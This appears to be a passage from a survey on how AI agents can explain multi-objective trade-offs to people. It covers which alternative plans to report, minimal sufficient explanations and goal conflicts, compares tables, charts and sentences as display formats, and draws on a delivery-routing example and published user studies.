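E is 1 for people who saw explanations and 0 for the others. M is 1 if the robot's plan did not fit the person's priorities. For a typical participant and question, the results are:

| | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fitted the person's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Plan did not fit them | 44% | 75% |

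The bottom row matters most, because catching a badly weighted plan is the main reason to read a report. Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance on these plans. They were also no less confident than when the plan was right, at about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points (interval 0.09 to 0.74). With explanations, a typical participant would still accept about one bad plan in four.

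This is good evidence that the explanation as a whole works, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. The control group had to work out the alternatives from the map, while the other group saw good alternatives with figures and could use a calculator to work out the cost of each. A plain list of the same alternatives might have worked as well as the sentences. The participants also had exact prices and had passed a test on applying them, so their task was easier than that of a building manager who only feels that collisions are "quite bad".

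### The option in the middle

The robot uses its own weights to choose which comparisons people see, so a reader checking whether those weights are right may never see the option that would reveal an error in them.

Suppose someone has set the dispatch agent's incident price to 5 euros, while the firm's real price is 10. With CO2 at 50 cents, the agent chooses route A, which totals 56 euros against 57 for B and 62.50 for C. To find rivals to report, the agent searches for a route that lowers the incident rate by at least 1.0 and for one that lowers emissions by at least 5 kg. Both searches return route C, and no route is cheaper than A. The manager totals the two reported routes at the firm's real prices, gets 66 euros for A and 67 for C, and approves A. Route B would have totaled 63, but the report omits it, so the manager misses a better route even though the report's figures and the manager's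 arithmetic are all correct.

Requiring a smaller improvement would have found B, but might produce trivial comparisons elsewhere. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) uses a similar sentence but searches for several alternatives per objective. Its algorithm repeatedly raises the required improvement by a fixed step until it reaches a maximum value or has enough alternatives. Starting from route A's 12 kg of CO2, steps of 2 kg would first find B at 10 kg and then C. The algorithm also skips an objective if an earlier alternative has improved it by a full step. This avoids some repetition, but the report still gets longer.

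The agent can also choose which options to show so that no reader loses much by choosing only among them. Kim et al., in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute small portfolios of policies which guarantee that, for every preference in a given family, at least one policy in the portfolio is close to the best available. Designers can accept a looser guarantee to get a smaller portfolio. In the example above, the manager who sees only A and C gets a route that costs 66 euros instead of 63, which is less than 5% worse. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the firm.

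The guarantee covers only the chosen family of preferences. Kim et al. use generalised means, which range from the ordinary average to the minimum. In their standard form, these means treat all entries alike, so a dispatcher who is unsure about the price of CO2 would need a portfolio built for a range of prices instead.

### What "not worth it" leaves out

The last part of Sukkerd and colleagues' sentence states a judgement without justification. Route A's saving of 6 euros is not worth the extra incidents and emissions because those cost 9 euros at the firm's prices. But 8 of the 9 euros come from the incident price, and readers can't tell from the sentence whether that price is reasonable.

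The method can also report how much each objective contributes to a plan's total cost. A careful reader could work out the weights from that, but not where they came from. A better explanation for the manager might be: "Route A would save 6 euros, but its extra incidents and CO2 cost 9 euros at current prices. Route A would be better if the incident price fell below 6.25 euros." The manager can then decide whether 6.25 euros is a plausible price, which is easier than deciding whether something is "worth it".

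### The fewest reasons that settle a comparison

An agent can list every gain and loss when it has three objectives, but with ten or more the list becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues, whose agents learn a separate value for each part of the reward, shorten the list to a "minimal sufficient explanation", which is the smallest set of the chosen action's advantages that together outweigh all of its disadvantages.

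Suppose the dispatch agent tracks seven objectives, all converted to euros at the firm's prices, and compares its chosen route with one rival.

| Objective | Advantage of the chosen route (euros) |
|---|---|
| Incidents | +9 |
| Tolls | +5 |
| CO2 | +3 |
| Driver overtime | +2 |
| Fuel | −6 |
| Late parcels | −4 |
| Noise | −1 |

The disadvantages add up to 11 euros. The agent adds advantages from the largest down until it passes that figure. Incidents alone give 9, which isn't enough, but incidents and tolls give 14, so these two form the list. In symbols, with Δ for the advantage on objective c and d for the sum of the disadvantages, the list is

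$$\text{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

The agent can explain why it mentioned tolls by giving a second list, which contains the fewest disadvantages that would outweigh the first list without that list's smallest entry. Without the lower tolls, the first list is worth 9 euros. Extra fuel and late parcels together cost 10 euros, so they make up the second list. Using four of the seven objectives, the agent can now report that fewer incidents and lower tolls outweigh everything against the route, and that without the lower tolls, the extra fuel and late parcels would have outweighed the benefit of fewer incidents.

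How much shorter the short version is depends on how the two routes compare. If they are almost equal, the agent may need every entry, making the short version as long as the full one. If the chosen route is better on everything, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, so Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both lists empty.

Because the method ranks reasons by their size after weighting, an objective with too low a weight tends to drop out of the explanation. In the example, the short explanation omits noise. If the firm has underpriced noise by a factor of ten, the disadvantages really add up to 20 euros against advantages of 19, and the agent has chosen the wrong route. A manager couldn't notice this error from the short explanation. It suits a reader who accepts the weights and wants to know what drove a decision, but someone auditing the weights needs the full list.

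*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) introduced the idea in a stricter form. It breaks an action's value into terms, each of which is how often the agent expects to reach a kind of situation, multiplied by the reward for being there. An explanation is sufficient if the terms it includes show that the action would still beat every other action even if all the omitted terms took their worst possible value. This ensures that nothing omitted could change which action is best, but it can make explanations longer, and it doesn't list the action's disadvantages.

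In practice, the explanations were short. Khan and colleagues applied the method to a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands, with explanations meant for a carer. An explanation could have used up to 19 terms, but none of the 382 randomly generated starting situations needed more than six. In a second system, which recommends university courses, one term was enough in 134 cases and the other 48 needed two. The second-best action was on average worth 46% as much as the best in the one-term cases, and 81% as much in the two-term cases. Close decisions take more terms to explain, so a long explanation is a rough sign that the agent nearly chose another action.

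### Letting the user name the alternative

Khan and colleagues also showed the course recommendations to 37 computer science students at the University of Waterloo. Each student rated three of the system's explanations, for 111 ratings in all. Students initially disagreed with 26 of the recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. In most of the other cases, the students still disagreed because of something the system did not model, such as their interests or career plans. The study had no correct answers, so the nine cases show that explanations can persuade, but not that the students were right to change their minds.

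The students kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they had in mind, which the system did not explain. The researchers then extended it to show the same terms for the student's own choice. An automatic search for alternatives may not answer this question, because the user's favourite may be dominated and so left out. The dispatch agent's search never returns route D, but a driver who has taken D for years will want to know what is wrong with it. "It costs 12 euros more than B and is worse on everything else" is probably the most useful line in the report for that driver.

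In *RADAR-X* (2020), an interactive planning system, the user lists actions they expected in the plan. If those actions can't all be combined, the system tries subsets of the list and shows which subsets work. In a firefighting example, the user might keep two actions, sending large engines from a particular station and addressing the media, and the system then builds a plan that includes both. The user doesn't need to know any weights or propose a complete alternative.

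### Goals that cannot be met together

People often think about which goals must be met, rather than how much of one goal to give up for another. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses goals that a plan either meets or fails to meet. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so no plan includes both. The explanation for leaving out dinner is that it conflicts with the match.

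The method computes minimal unsolvable subsets and minimal correction sets. A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one of them makes the others in the group achievable together. A minimal correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable together, with no goal removed unnecessarily. Each correction set includes at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset.

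For example, the manager choosing a delivery route might set three limits: a cost of at most 50 euros, an incident rate of at most 1.0, and at most 8 kg of CO2. Route C meets the incident and CO2 limits but costs 55 euros, and every other route exceeds both of those limits. The budget therefore conflicts with the incident limit and, separately, with the CO2 limit. The manager can resolve both conflicts by dropping either the budget or the other two limits.

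Fouilhé and colleagues use these sets to answer several types of question, which they collected from future users at a manufacturing company. The system answers "Why is this goal not met?" with the conflicts and "How can I achieve it?" with the corrections. It has no information about how much each goal is worth, so it leaves the user to judge whether one goal is worth giving up for another.

Its weakness is that it treats each limit as sharp. If the manager raises the budget from 50 to 55 euros, both conflicts disappear and C meets every goal. An explanation that only names the conflicting goals leaves out that 5 more euros would have been enough. For objectives measured in numbers, the agent should also report how far each limit would have to move to resolve the conflict.

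The number of conflicts can also grow exponentially with the number of goals. The main task in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment had 19 goals, which produced 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) offers a filter for users who build a plan in rounds. If the goals added in the latest round make the plan impossible, the system shows only the conflicts that involve at least one of those goals.

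Fouilhé and colleagues instead put a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, between the user and the planner. It translates questions into formal queries and summarises the answers, while a conventional planner computes the conflicts. They compared this setup with a menu of fixed questions and template answers. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable set of compatible goals. Neither the planner nor the language model knew the goals' values. The 66 people with the language model scored 20.8 out of 27 on average, and the 65 with the menu scored 20.5, a difference well within chance. Yet the language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful.

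The language model correctly identified both the type of question and the goals in 91% of a sample of 100 questions. The researchers did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate. The menu had an advantage here because its answers came straight from the computed sets.

### Summarising a whole set of policies

Sometimes a person has to pick one of an agent's many policies before the agent acts. Showing one alternative per objective doesn't help much then, because there is no chosen policy yet to compare them with.

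*Navigating Trade-offs* groups the policies by both behaviour and results, and presents one typical member of each group. To describe behaviour, the method runs each policy 50 times and keeps the five situations in which the choice of action matters most, meaning those with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values. The person choosing a policy can also watch these situations as short video clips.

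The main case study is a simulated car on a busy highway that should drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. The researchers tried 1,000 weightings of these objectives, and 12 policies remained after they filtered out the dominated ones. All 12 avoided collisions, so the trade-off was between speed and lane position. The researchers grouped the policies once by results and once by behaviour, and agreement between the two groupings was mostly close to chance. For example, three fast policies had similar results, but the clips showed that two of them overtook flexibly while the third always stayed well behind the car in front.

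The method searches for groupings of policies that are coherent in both results and behaviour. It offers several, so the user can pick one according to which of the two matters more. On a combined measure of quality, it clearly beat a standard clustering method in a simulated moon landing (2.45 to 1.75), was slightly ahead in the highway task (1.73 to 1.66), and was roughly level in two other tasks. These scores measure how coherent the groups are, and don't show that the groups help people choose better policies.

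In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of policies that have similar value vectors but behave differently. They built a version of the Deep Sea Treasure game in which treasures lie to the left and right of the submarine. Two policies can be neighbours on the Pareto front, with nearly the same treasure value and travel time, while one always goes left and the other always goes right. If the left side were a foreign country's waters, a naval commander would care a great deal which policy was running.

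Their method records 50 runs of each policy, and a neural network turns each run into a list of numbers that describes the behaviour. Averaging these lists gives one point per policy. For each pair of neighbours on the front, the method divides the distance between their behaviours by the distance between their results. A person then inspects the pairs with an unusually high ratio. The ratio can't show whether a difference matters, since that depends on facts outside the model, such as who controls the waters. If the difference does matter, the designers have left out an objective, and they can add it and train the agent again.

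## How do tables, charts and sentences show the same trade-off?

Once the dispatch agent has chosen which rejected routes to show, it has to present twelve numbers for four routes and three objectives. It can use a table, a chart or a few sentences, but each makes some comparisons easy and others slow or impossible.

### Tables

The table that introduced the four delivery routes is what decision analysts call a consequence table, with one row per option and one column per objective. Each row shows how a route performs on every objective, and each column compares the routes on one objective. The figures keep their own units, so a manager can check 46 euros against an invoice. Patterns are harder to see, because to find out that D is dominated, the reader has to compare it with another route in all three columns. This gets tedious as the number of routes grows.

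The agent can save the reader some subtraction by listing differences from the route it chose. This version compares the other routes with B, with CO2 at 50 cents a kilogram:

| Instead of B | Cost (euros) | Incidents per 10,000 trips | CO2 (kg) | Total at the firm's prices (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | +0.8 | +2 | +3.00 |
| C | +9 | −0.3 | −4 | +4.00 |
| D | +12 | +0.1 | +1 | +13.50 |

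Less is better on all three objectives, and D has a plus sign in every column, so the reader can rule it out immediately. But this table leaves out B's own cost, so a manager with a budget of 45 euros couldn't tell that B is too expensive.

The last column is optional, but without it the reader can't tell why the agent preferred B to A. A hurried reader may look only at the totals in that column, which depend on prices the reader might dispute, so an agent that includes it should at least print the prices beside the totals.

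Plus signs also stop working if higher numbers are better for some objectives and worse for others. If the firm counted parcels delivered on time, a plus would be good in that column and bad in the others. Colour can help. *Qualitatively Coherent Representation Makes Decision-Making Easier with Binary-Colored Multi-Attribute Tables*, an eye-tracking study, reports that people choose more easily from a two-colour table if the colours consistently stand for quality. A heat map extends this by shading every cell on a scale, for instance from worst to best. *EventColumn* (2026) describes a tool called LineUp that draws a small bar in each cell and lets users sort the rows and change the weights.

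### Bars

In a bar chart, the agent can draw a separate panel for each objective, with its own units and four bars, one for each route. Putting all three objectives on a single axis doesn't work with raw numbers. If D's cost of 58 euros gets a bar 58 mm tall, its incident rate of 1.3 gets a bar 1.3 mm tall, although the firm values avoiding those incidents at 13 euros.

A chart can also show everything in euros. Route B then has bars of 46, 12 and 5, which stack to 63, and route C has bars of 55, 9 and 3, which stack to 67. This shows what drove the choice, but each bar combines an amount with a price. B's 12 euros for incidents would look the same if the incident rate were twice as high and the price per incident were half as high.

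The bars should start at zero. If the cost axis started at 35 euros, B's bar would be more than twice as long as A's, although B costs only 15% more. An agent that draws its own charts can check for this mistake. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) requires a data-analysis agent to compare every finished chart with its source table, including the units, scales and baselines, before showing it to anyone.

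### Scatter plots and decision maps

A scatter plot uses one axis for each of two objectives. If cost increases to the right and CO2 increases upward, the best corner is the bottom left. A is farthest left and highest, C is well to the right and lowest, and B is between them. D is above and to the right of both B and C, so a reader can see that it is dominated without comparing numbers. The plot also shows that B lies 0.4 kg above the straight line from A to C, which is hard to see in a table and is why no weighted sum of cost and CO2 alone can select B.

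Leaving an objective off the chart is a serious problem, though. If the agent plots incidents against CO2, C is best on both, and A and B look as pointless as D. A and B are worth considering only because they are cheaper, and the chart doesn't show cost. The agent can use the size of the dots to show a third objective. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (2019) puts the limit for such bubble charts at five objectives, which requires a three-dimensional plot.

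The agent could also draw one plot for each pair of objectives. Three objectives need three plots, six need 15 and ten need 45. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (2023), a survey of decision-support methods, points out that it then becomes difficult to follow particular options from plot to plot.

An interactive decision map plots two objectives on the axes and shows a third as contour lines. Suppose each line shows the lowest emissions available for a given budget, under one limit on the incident rate. With a limit of 2.0, the line starts at 40 euros and 12 kg, then drops to 10 kg at 46 euros and 6 kg at 55 euros. A limit of 1.2 rules out A, so that line starts at 46 euros. A limit of 1.0 leaves only C, so that line starts at 55 euros. The reader can see that tightening the limit from 2.0 to 1.0 raises the minimum cost by 15 euros.

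The lines may touch but never cross, so the map reads like a topographical one. Sliders set limits on a fourth and fifth objective, and the software redraws the lines as the reader moves the sliders. The map suits problems like the reservoir, which has thousands of possible policies, and is unnecessary for choosing among four routes. The software has to approximate the front in advance, and the map doesn't show individual options. The reader picks a point on a line, and the software finds the policy that achieves it.

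### Putting every objective on the same scale

Some charts need all the objectives on a common scale. *Preference-Optimal Multi-Metric Weighting for Parallel Coordinate Plots* (2025) uses a common formula, shown here for objectives where less is better:

$$s = 1 - \frac{f - f^{\min}}{f^{\max} - f^{\min}}$$

Here f is an option's figure on one objective, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest figures in the set. The best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0, so up always means better. For the four routes, the scores are:

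| Route | Cost, D included | Cost, D removed | Incidents | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.00 | – | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Removing D doesn't affect the incident or CO2 scores, because D was neither the best nor the worst on those objectives. But D was the most expensive route. Without it, the 9-euro gap between B and C grows from 0.50 to 0.60 on the chart, and C drops to the bottom of the cost axis, even though no route's price has changed.

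This can reverse a ranking. If a manager weights the rescaled scores 45% for cost, 30% for incidents and 25% for CO2, C beats B by 0.625 to 0.602 with D in the set. Removing D puts B ahead of C by 0.572 to 0.550, even though D is a route nobody should take. The dispatch agent's own totals don't have this problem, because the agent prices each unit in euros and never rescales.

*Preference-Optimal Multi-Metric Weighting* takes its lowest and highest figures from the Pareto front, which would exclude D. A new option on the front can still stretch the scale. If the agent added the 80-euro foot courier, the cost gap between B and C would shrink to about 0.23. Rescaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If every route cost between 40 and 40.50 euros, that 50-cent range would fill the whole axis.

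A safer method is to fix the ends of each axis independently of the options shown, for example at 0 and 80 euros in every report. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a robot-planning interface that compares a path the user draws with the best and worst possible paths. Whatever the range, the agent should print the real figures at both ends of each axis.

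### One line or one polygon per option

A parallel coordinates plot places one vertical axis per objective side by side and draws each option as a line across all of them. With the rescaled scores, A's line starts at the top of the cost axis and drops to the bottom of the other two. C's line starts near the bottom and rises to the top. D's line stays below B's on every axis because B beats D on every objective, which makes D a dominated option.

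If many lines cross between two neighbouring axes, those objectives conflict. If the lines run roughly parallel, options that do well on one objective also do well on the other, as *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025) explains for the settings of a crystal furnace. The routes' lines cross repeatedly between cost and incidents, but none cross between incidents and CO2, because the routes rank C, B, D, A on both.

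That agreement is visible only because the two axes are next to each other. If cost were in the middle, the reader would see crossings on both sides and might conclude that all three objectives conflict. A plot of six objectives shows only five of the 15 pairs next to each other. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* describes a method that orders the axes by measuring how strongly each pair of objectives is correlated and placing conflicting ones together. An axis that points the wrong way also makes agreement look like conflict.

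Parallel coordinates plots can show many objectives, but they fill up with lines. In an example in *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation*, the reader can barely tell 50 solutions apart. The plots also take some learning. *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (2017) notes that they are less straightforward than scatter plots, though they have become the dominant display for problems with many objectives.

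A radar chart arranges the same axes as spokes around a centre and joins each option's scores into a polygon. People can easily recognise and compare the shapes. *Preference-Optimal Multi-Metric Weighting* uses this by placing radar charts on a map, with similar shapes close together. The user picks a shape, and the software calculates weights that lead to it.

But the area of a polygon is a poor guide to quality. Route A scores 0 on two of its three spokes, so its polygon has no area, even though A is the best route for a firm that cares mostly about cost. With four or more spokes, the area also depends on their order. An option that scores 1 on two of four objectives and 0 on the others forms a triangle if those two spokes are next to each other, but only a line if they are opposite.

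Neither chart normally shows how important each objective is, but a prototype from the US Air Force Research Laboratory does. It compares several plans for unmanned vehicles, with a column for each objective and a colour and letter for each plan. In *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status*, Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2015) explain that the most important objective goes on the left, wider columns mark higher priorities, and dashed lines mark warning levels.

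### Sentences

The agent can also put a comparison into words: "Route C would cost 9 euros more than B, with 0.3 fewer incidents per 10,000 trips and 4 kg less CO2." Readers need no training to understand this sentence, and it works over the phone. But it covers only one pair of routes. Comparing B with all three others on cost, incidents and CO2 takes nine differences, which few readers will keep in mind.

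The wording of a sentence can change a reader's impression as much as the axis of a chart can. Moving from route A to route B lowers the incident rate from 2.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 trips. The agent could describe this as 40% fewer incidents or as one fewer every 12,500 trips. Both are correct, but the first sounds like a much stronger reason to pay 6 euros more. Using the same unit in every report at least keeps the emphasis the same from one decision to the next.

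*Charts as Epistemic Actions* advises its agent to use a sentence or compact table for a few exact values, a short ranking or a two-way comparison, and to add a chart only if it helps people see a pattern, spread, trend or scale. This is a working rule rather than an experimental result, but it fits the dispatch agent's usual case of one chosen route and two or three alternatives.

A system that answers questions doesn't have to fit everything into its first few sentences, but the reader has to know what to ask. In a pilot of Fouilhé and colleagues' planning system, lay users struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range, so the design includes a component that suggests questions.

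### How well people choose with each format

Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, had people choose holiday packages using a table, parallel coordinates or a grid of scatter plots. They measured accuracy by how closely each choice matched the preferences the person had reported. The three formats were similar on most measures, but people decided faster with the table. If people form their preferences while they choose, as Cibulski (2024) argues in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, this accuracy measure may count a change of mind as a mistake.

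*Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids*, by contrast, found that parallel coordinates helped people understand the trade-offs between objectives better than a plain table did. Both results could be right, since a chart may teach people more about the whole set of options without helping them pick one.

*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared scatter plot grids, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts. No chart type had a strong advantage in accuracy, but people were faster with heat maps. Frequent chart users did better, which suggests that training helps. The results also suggested a limit to how many dimensions people take into account, so readers may not consider extra objectives added to a chart.

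Letting people adjust a chart doesn't always help either. In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues (2019) gave 142 people a problem about a factory that discharges waste into a lake. Some participants moved sliders and watched the trade-off diagram change, while others saw six fixed examples. Each answer's score was the share of randomly generated strategies further from the Pareto front than that answer, so guessing would average about 0.5.

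With two objectives and two sliders, the interactive group scored 0.74 and the static group 0.55. With three objectives and two sliders, the interactive group scored 0.43, which is below the level of guessing, and the static group 0.57. With three sliders, the groups did not differ significantly on either problem. Oprean and colleagues suggest that people with fixed examples had to think harder about the system, or copied a good example. Half of the participants saw the objectives labelled A, B and C instead of money, water quality and reliability. On questions about how the system worked, they scored 0.28, while those who saw the real names scored 0.59.

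### Can people read an agent's priorities from bars?

Other experiments have used agents directly. Behymer and colleagues compared bar and pie charts for monitoring a drone's plan. Colour showed whether each parameter, such as fuel or arrival time, was normal, slightly off or badly off, and the width of its bar or the size of its slice showed how important it was. Twelve employees of an Air Force base each answered 192 questions on charts with three, five or seven parameters. They got 97% right overall and were significantly faster with the bars. They rated the two formats equally with three parameters and slightly preferred bars with five or seven. But each chart showed a single plan, and nobody had to choose between plans, so the experiment only indirectly supports using bars to show trade-offs.

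*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested bars that do compare options. The agent played a simple strategy game and learned a separate value for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to friendly forts. "Reward bars" showed these values for each possible attack. The other display was a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw the bars, the maps, both or neither over 14 decisions.

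At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Only those who had seen both displays did significantly better than those who had seen neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012) and the maps a weaker one (p = 0.086). Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent wrongly predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies. The agent had learned with SARSA, so its estimates accounted for the random moves it made during training.

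But more information had drawbacks. Participants also predicted each attack before seeing it. At three of the 14 decisions, those with both displays predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, against 10 times for the other three groups combined.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which 127 people tried to work out the priorities of simulated drivers and 159 people did the same for Pac-Man players. Participants saw either typical situations or ones where the choice of action mattered most, shown as short videos or as still images with reward bars. The bars improved accuracy in both games. Choosing important situations helped only in Pac-Man, and combining them with the bars made no significant difference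 overall. Important situations may help when priorities are close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants who saw the bars were 55% accurate with important situations and 44% accurate with typical ones, but the confidence intervals overlap.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) also shows the consequences of the action the agent rejected. In its videos, the agent's car continues along the highway while a red outline shows where it would have gone after the agent's second-best action. People again had to identify the agent's priorities. Each person used one type of display in the first study and all three types in the second.

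| Display | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | – |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

Participants in the second study always saw the combination of bars and videos last, so practice may have improved their results with it, but practice can't explain the results of the first study. The bars show how much the agent expects from each objective, and the videos show what those expectations mean on the road. Yet 53% of participants in the second study ranked the combination last, and 57% ranked the videos alone first.

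Both studies trained their agents with Hybrid Reward Architecture, the method that gave wrong separate values in Cliffworld. That matters less for identifying priorities, which is all the participants had to do. A manager who wants to know what a rejected route would have cost needs accurate figures.

### Recent comparisons of charts and text

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, had 213 people adjust a simulated machine to cook a perfect soft-boiled egg. An optimiser recommended settings, and participants had up to five attempts at each of six eggs. Each participant did part of the task without explanations and part with one of three kinds: a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text about which settings to change. Every kind of explanation improved success and understanding, and the format made no difference. However,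 the task had a single goal, so participants didn't have to trade one objective against another.

Combining text with a chart works well in several studies. *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) tested charts of overlapping sets. People took an average of 2 minutes 45 seconds with text alone and 2 minutes 3 seconds with the chart alone, and they preferred having both to text alone. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) may help explain why. It let 24 people move freely between written explanations and a graph of causes and effects. They used the graph to understand the overall structure and turned to the text when a particular point was unclear.

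Users' ratings deserve less weight because the driving studies found that people can dislike the display that helps them most. In *A Mobile Application Front-End for Presenting Explainable AI Results* (2026), 12 users of a diabetes-risk app rated bar and pie charts equally clear, at 3.75 out of 5. They gave 4.50 to the text and 4.67 to text and graphics together. Cha and colleagues describe a study in which users preferred to set a robot's priorities by mixing colours on a palette rather than with sliders or a prism.

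### Matching the format to the number of objectives

With two objectives, a scatter plot leaves nothing out, and the positions of the points show which options dominate others. If there are only a few options, a small table or a sentence also works and gives exact figures.

A table in real units is the best default for three to six objectives. It needs no rescaling, people decide quickly with it, and the evidence that charts lead to better choices is mixed. A sentence above the table can compare the chosen option with its closest alternative. A parallel coordinates plot is worth learning to read when there are dozens of options and the reader can filter the lines. A decision map suits someone exploring a large Pareto front with limits in mind.

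Beyond about six objectives, no format makes everything easy to see. A heat map can help the reader find weak points, and the agent can lead with the few objectives that decide the comparison, as long as the full table stays available to anyone checking the weights. Six is a rule of thumb, since Dy and colleagues found signs of a limit but it probably varies with the reader and the decision. *Towards Understanding Decision Problems As a Goal of Visualization Design* (Cibulski and Bruckner, 2025) lists 15 features of a decision that matter when choosing a display, including expertise, urgency and stakes.

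The evidence for agents is strongest on a narrow task, working out which objectives a game-playing agent prioritizes. A manager's decision about whether to overrule an agent's choice of route is a different task, and none of these experiments showed people the same agent's options as a table, a scatter plot, parallel coordinates and sentences. A firm could run that comparison by planting a few badly weighted choices in its reports and counting how many its managers catch in each format.

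## How do the number of options and the layout affect people's choices?

Showing alternatives to the chosen plan makes a report longer but lets the reader see what the agent gave up. The most direct test of how many plans to show comes from military research on people who supervise several unmanned vehicles at once.

### One, four or eight plans

In a US Air Force experiment published in 2019, 12 employees of an Air Force base repeatedly chose one of eight vehicles to carry out a task. An agent generated a plan for each vehicle and showed its quality (10 to 60 points), duration (15 to 45 minutes), fuel use (5 to 22 gallons) and risk of detection by the enemy (5% to 60%). A detected vehicle earned no points. Each trial lasted 480 simulated minutes, enough for about 15 tasks. Participants had 30 real seconds to make each choice and lost 25 simulated minutes if they missed the deadline.

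The screen showed the agent's top plan, its top four or all eight as lines in a parallel coordinates plot. A line of text always named the agent's recommendation, and participants could look up the figures for all eight plans by moving the mouse, so the displays differed only in what people saw first. Participants worked with two agents, one that ranked plans on all four figures and one that they knew ignored detection. Everyone completed two trials with each combination of agent and display.

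People chose fastest with four plans and slowest with one. With one plan, they also used the look-ups more often and rated their workload higher. They were about 3 seconds faster with four plans than with eight, a difference the researchers doubted would matter in practice. The clearest difference in scores was with the agent that ignored detection, where participants did worse with one plan than with four. This agent's plan could be poor because it didn't account for detection, and people who saw only that plan had to find the alternatives themselves.

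With the agent that considered everything, vehicles were detected more often when the screen showed eight plans than when it showed one or four. This surprised the researchers, who had expected more detections with the other agent. They suggest that people watched the detection figures closely when they knew the agent ignored them, and that eight lines cluttered the screen. Another possible reason is that the fuller agent counted detection risk against plans when ranking them, so its top four would often have left out the riskiest plans, while the eight-plan display included them all. The other agent's ranking ignored detection, which would explain why the rise appeared with only one agent. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Whether a vehicle was detected also depended on a random draw after each choice, so the average risk of the chosen plans would have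 been a steadier measure than a count of detections.

With 12 people, a comparison of two displays has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The single-plan display was slower by far more than that. The difference in score between one plan and four only just reached significance (p = 0.05). Scores for four and eight plans did not differ significantly, but with so few people, that is weak evidence that they are equally good. Seven people preferred four plans, four preferred eight, and one wanted four from the fuller agent and eight from the other.

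Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) ran an earlier experiment with a similar game but no time limit on choices, and also found that showing a single plan was significantly less effective than showing several. They tried two ways of picking four plans, either the four with the most points or the best plan on each of the four figures. The second is close to showing one rival per objective. Neither way clearly beat the other, or showing all eight plans.

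In the later experiment, people's choices matched the agent's recommendation only 35% of the time. Choosing at random from eight plans would match it 12.5% of the time, so some of the matches were probably coincidences. The game had no agreed best plan for each task, so we can't tell how often ignoring the agent was a mistake. Several participants thought the agent gave too much weight to fuel, and many wanted to know the weights and thresholds it used.

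Showing four plans, with the rest one click away, is a reasonable default for a long list. Users of another military planning tool asked for something similar. In *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning* (Fouse, Marshall and colleagues, 2022), 22 people tried two layouts for plans that launch drones from commercial ships. One layout lined up a few measures across many plans, and the other gave more detail on each plan. People wanted to shortlist two or three plans with the many-plan layout and then compare them in the detailed one, but found it tiresome to switch between separate screens. They tended to prefer whichever layout they tried last, so their ratings are a poor guide to which was better.

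### Splitting one objective into several rows

The number of rows given to an objective can change how much it seems to matter. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to assign weights in a problem with three objectives, which the researchers broke down into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts set out in more detail. This happened with several ways of asking, though less when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

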